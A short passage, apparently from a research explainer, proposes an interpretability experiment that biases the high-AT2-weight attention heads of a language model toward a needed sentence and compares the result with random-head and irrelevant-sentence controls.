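Researchers could combine the approaches by adding a bias only in the heads with the largest AT2 weights, and only towards a sentence that the correct answer depends on but the model often fails to use. For comparison, they would apply the same bias in random heads, and towards an irrelevant sentence. If only the targeted bias improved the answers, that would be good evidence that those heads had been attending too little to that sentence.
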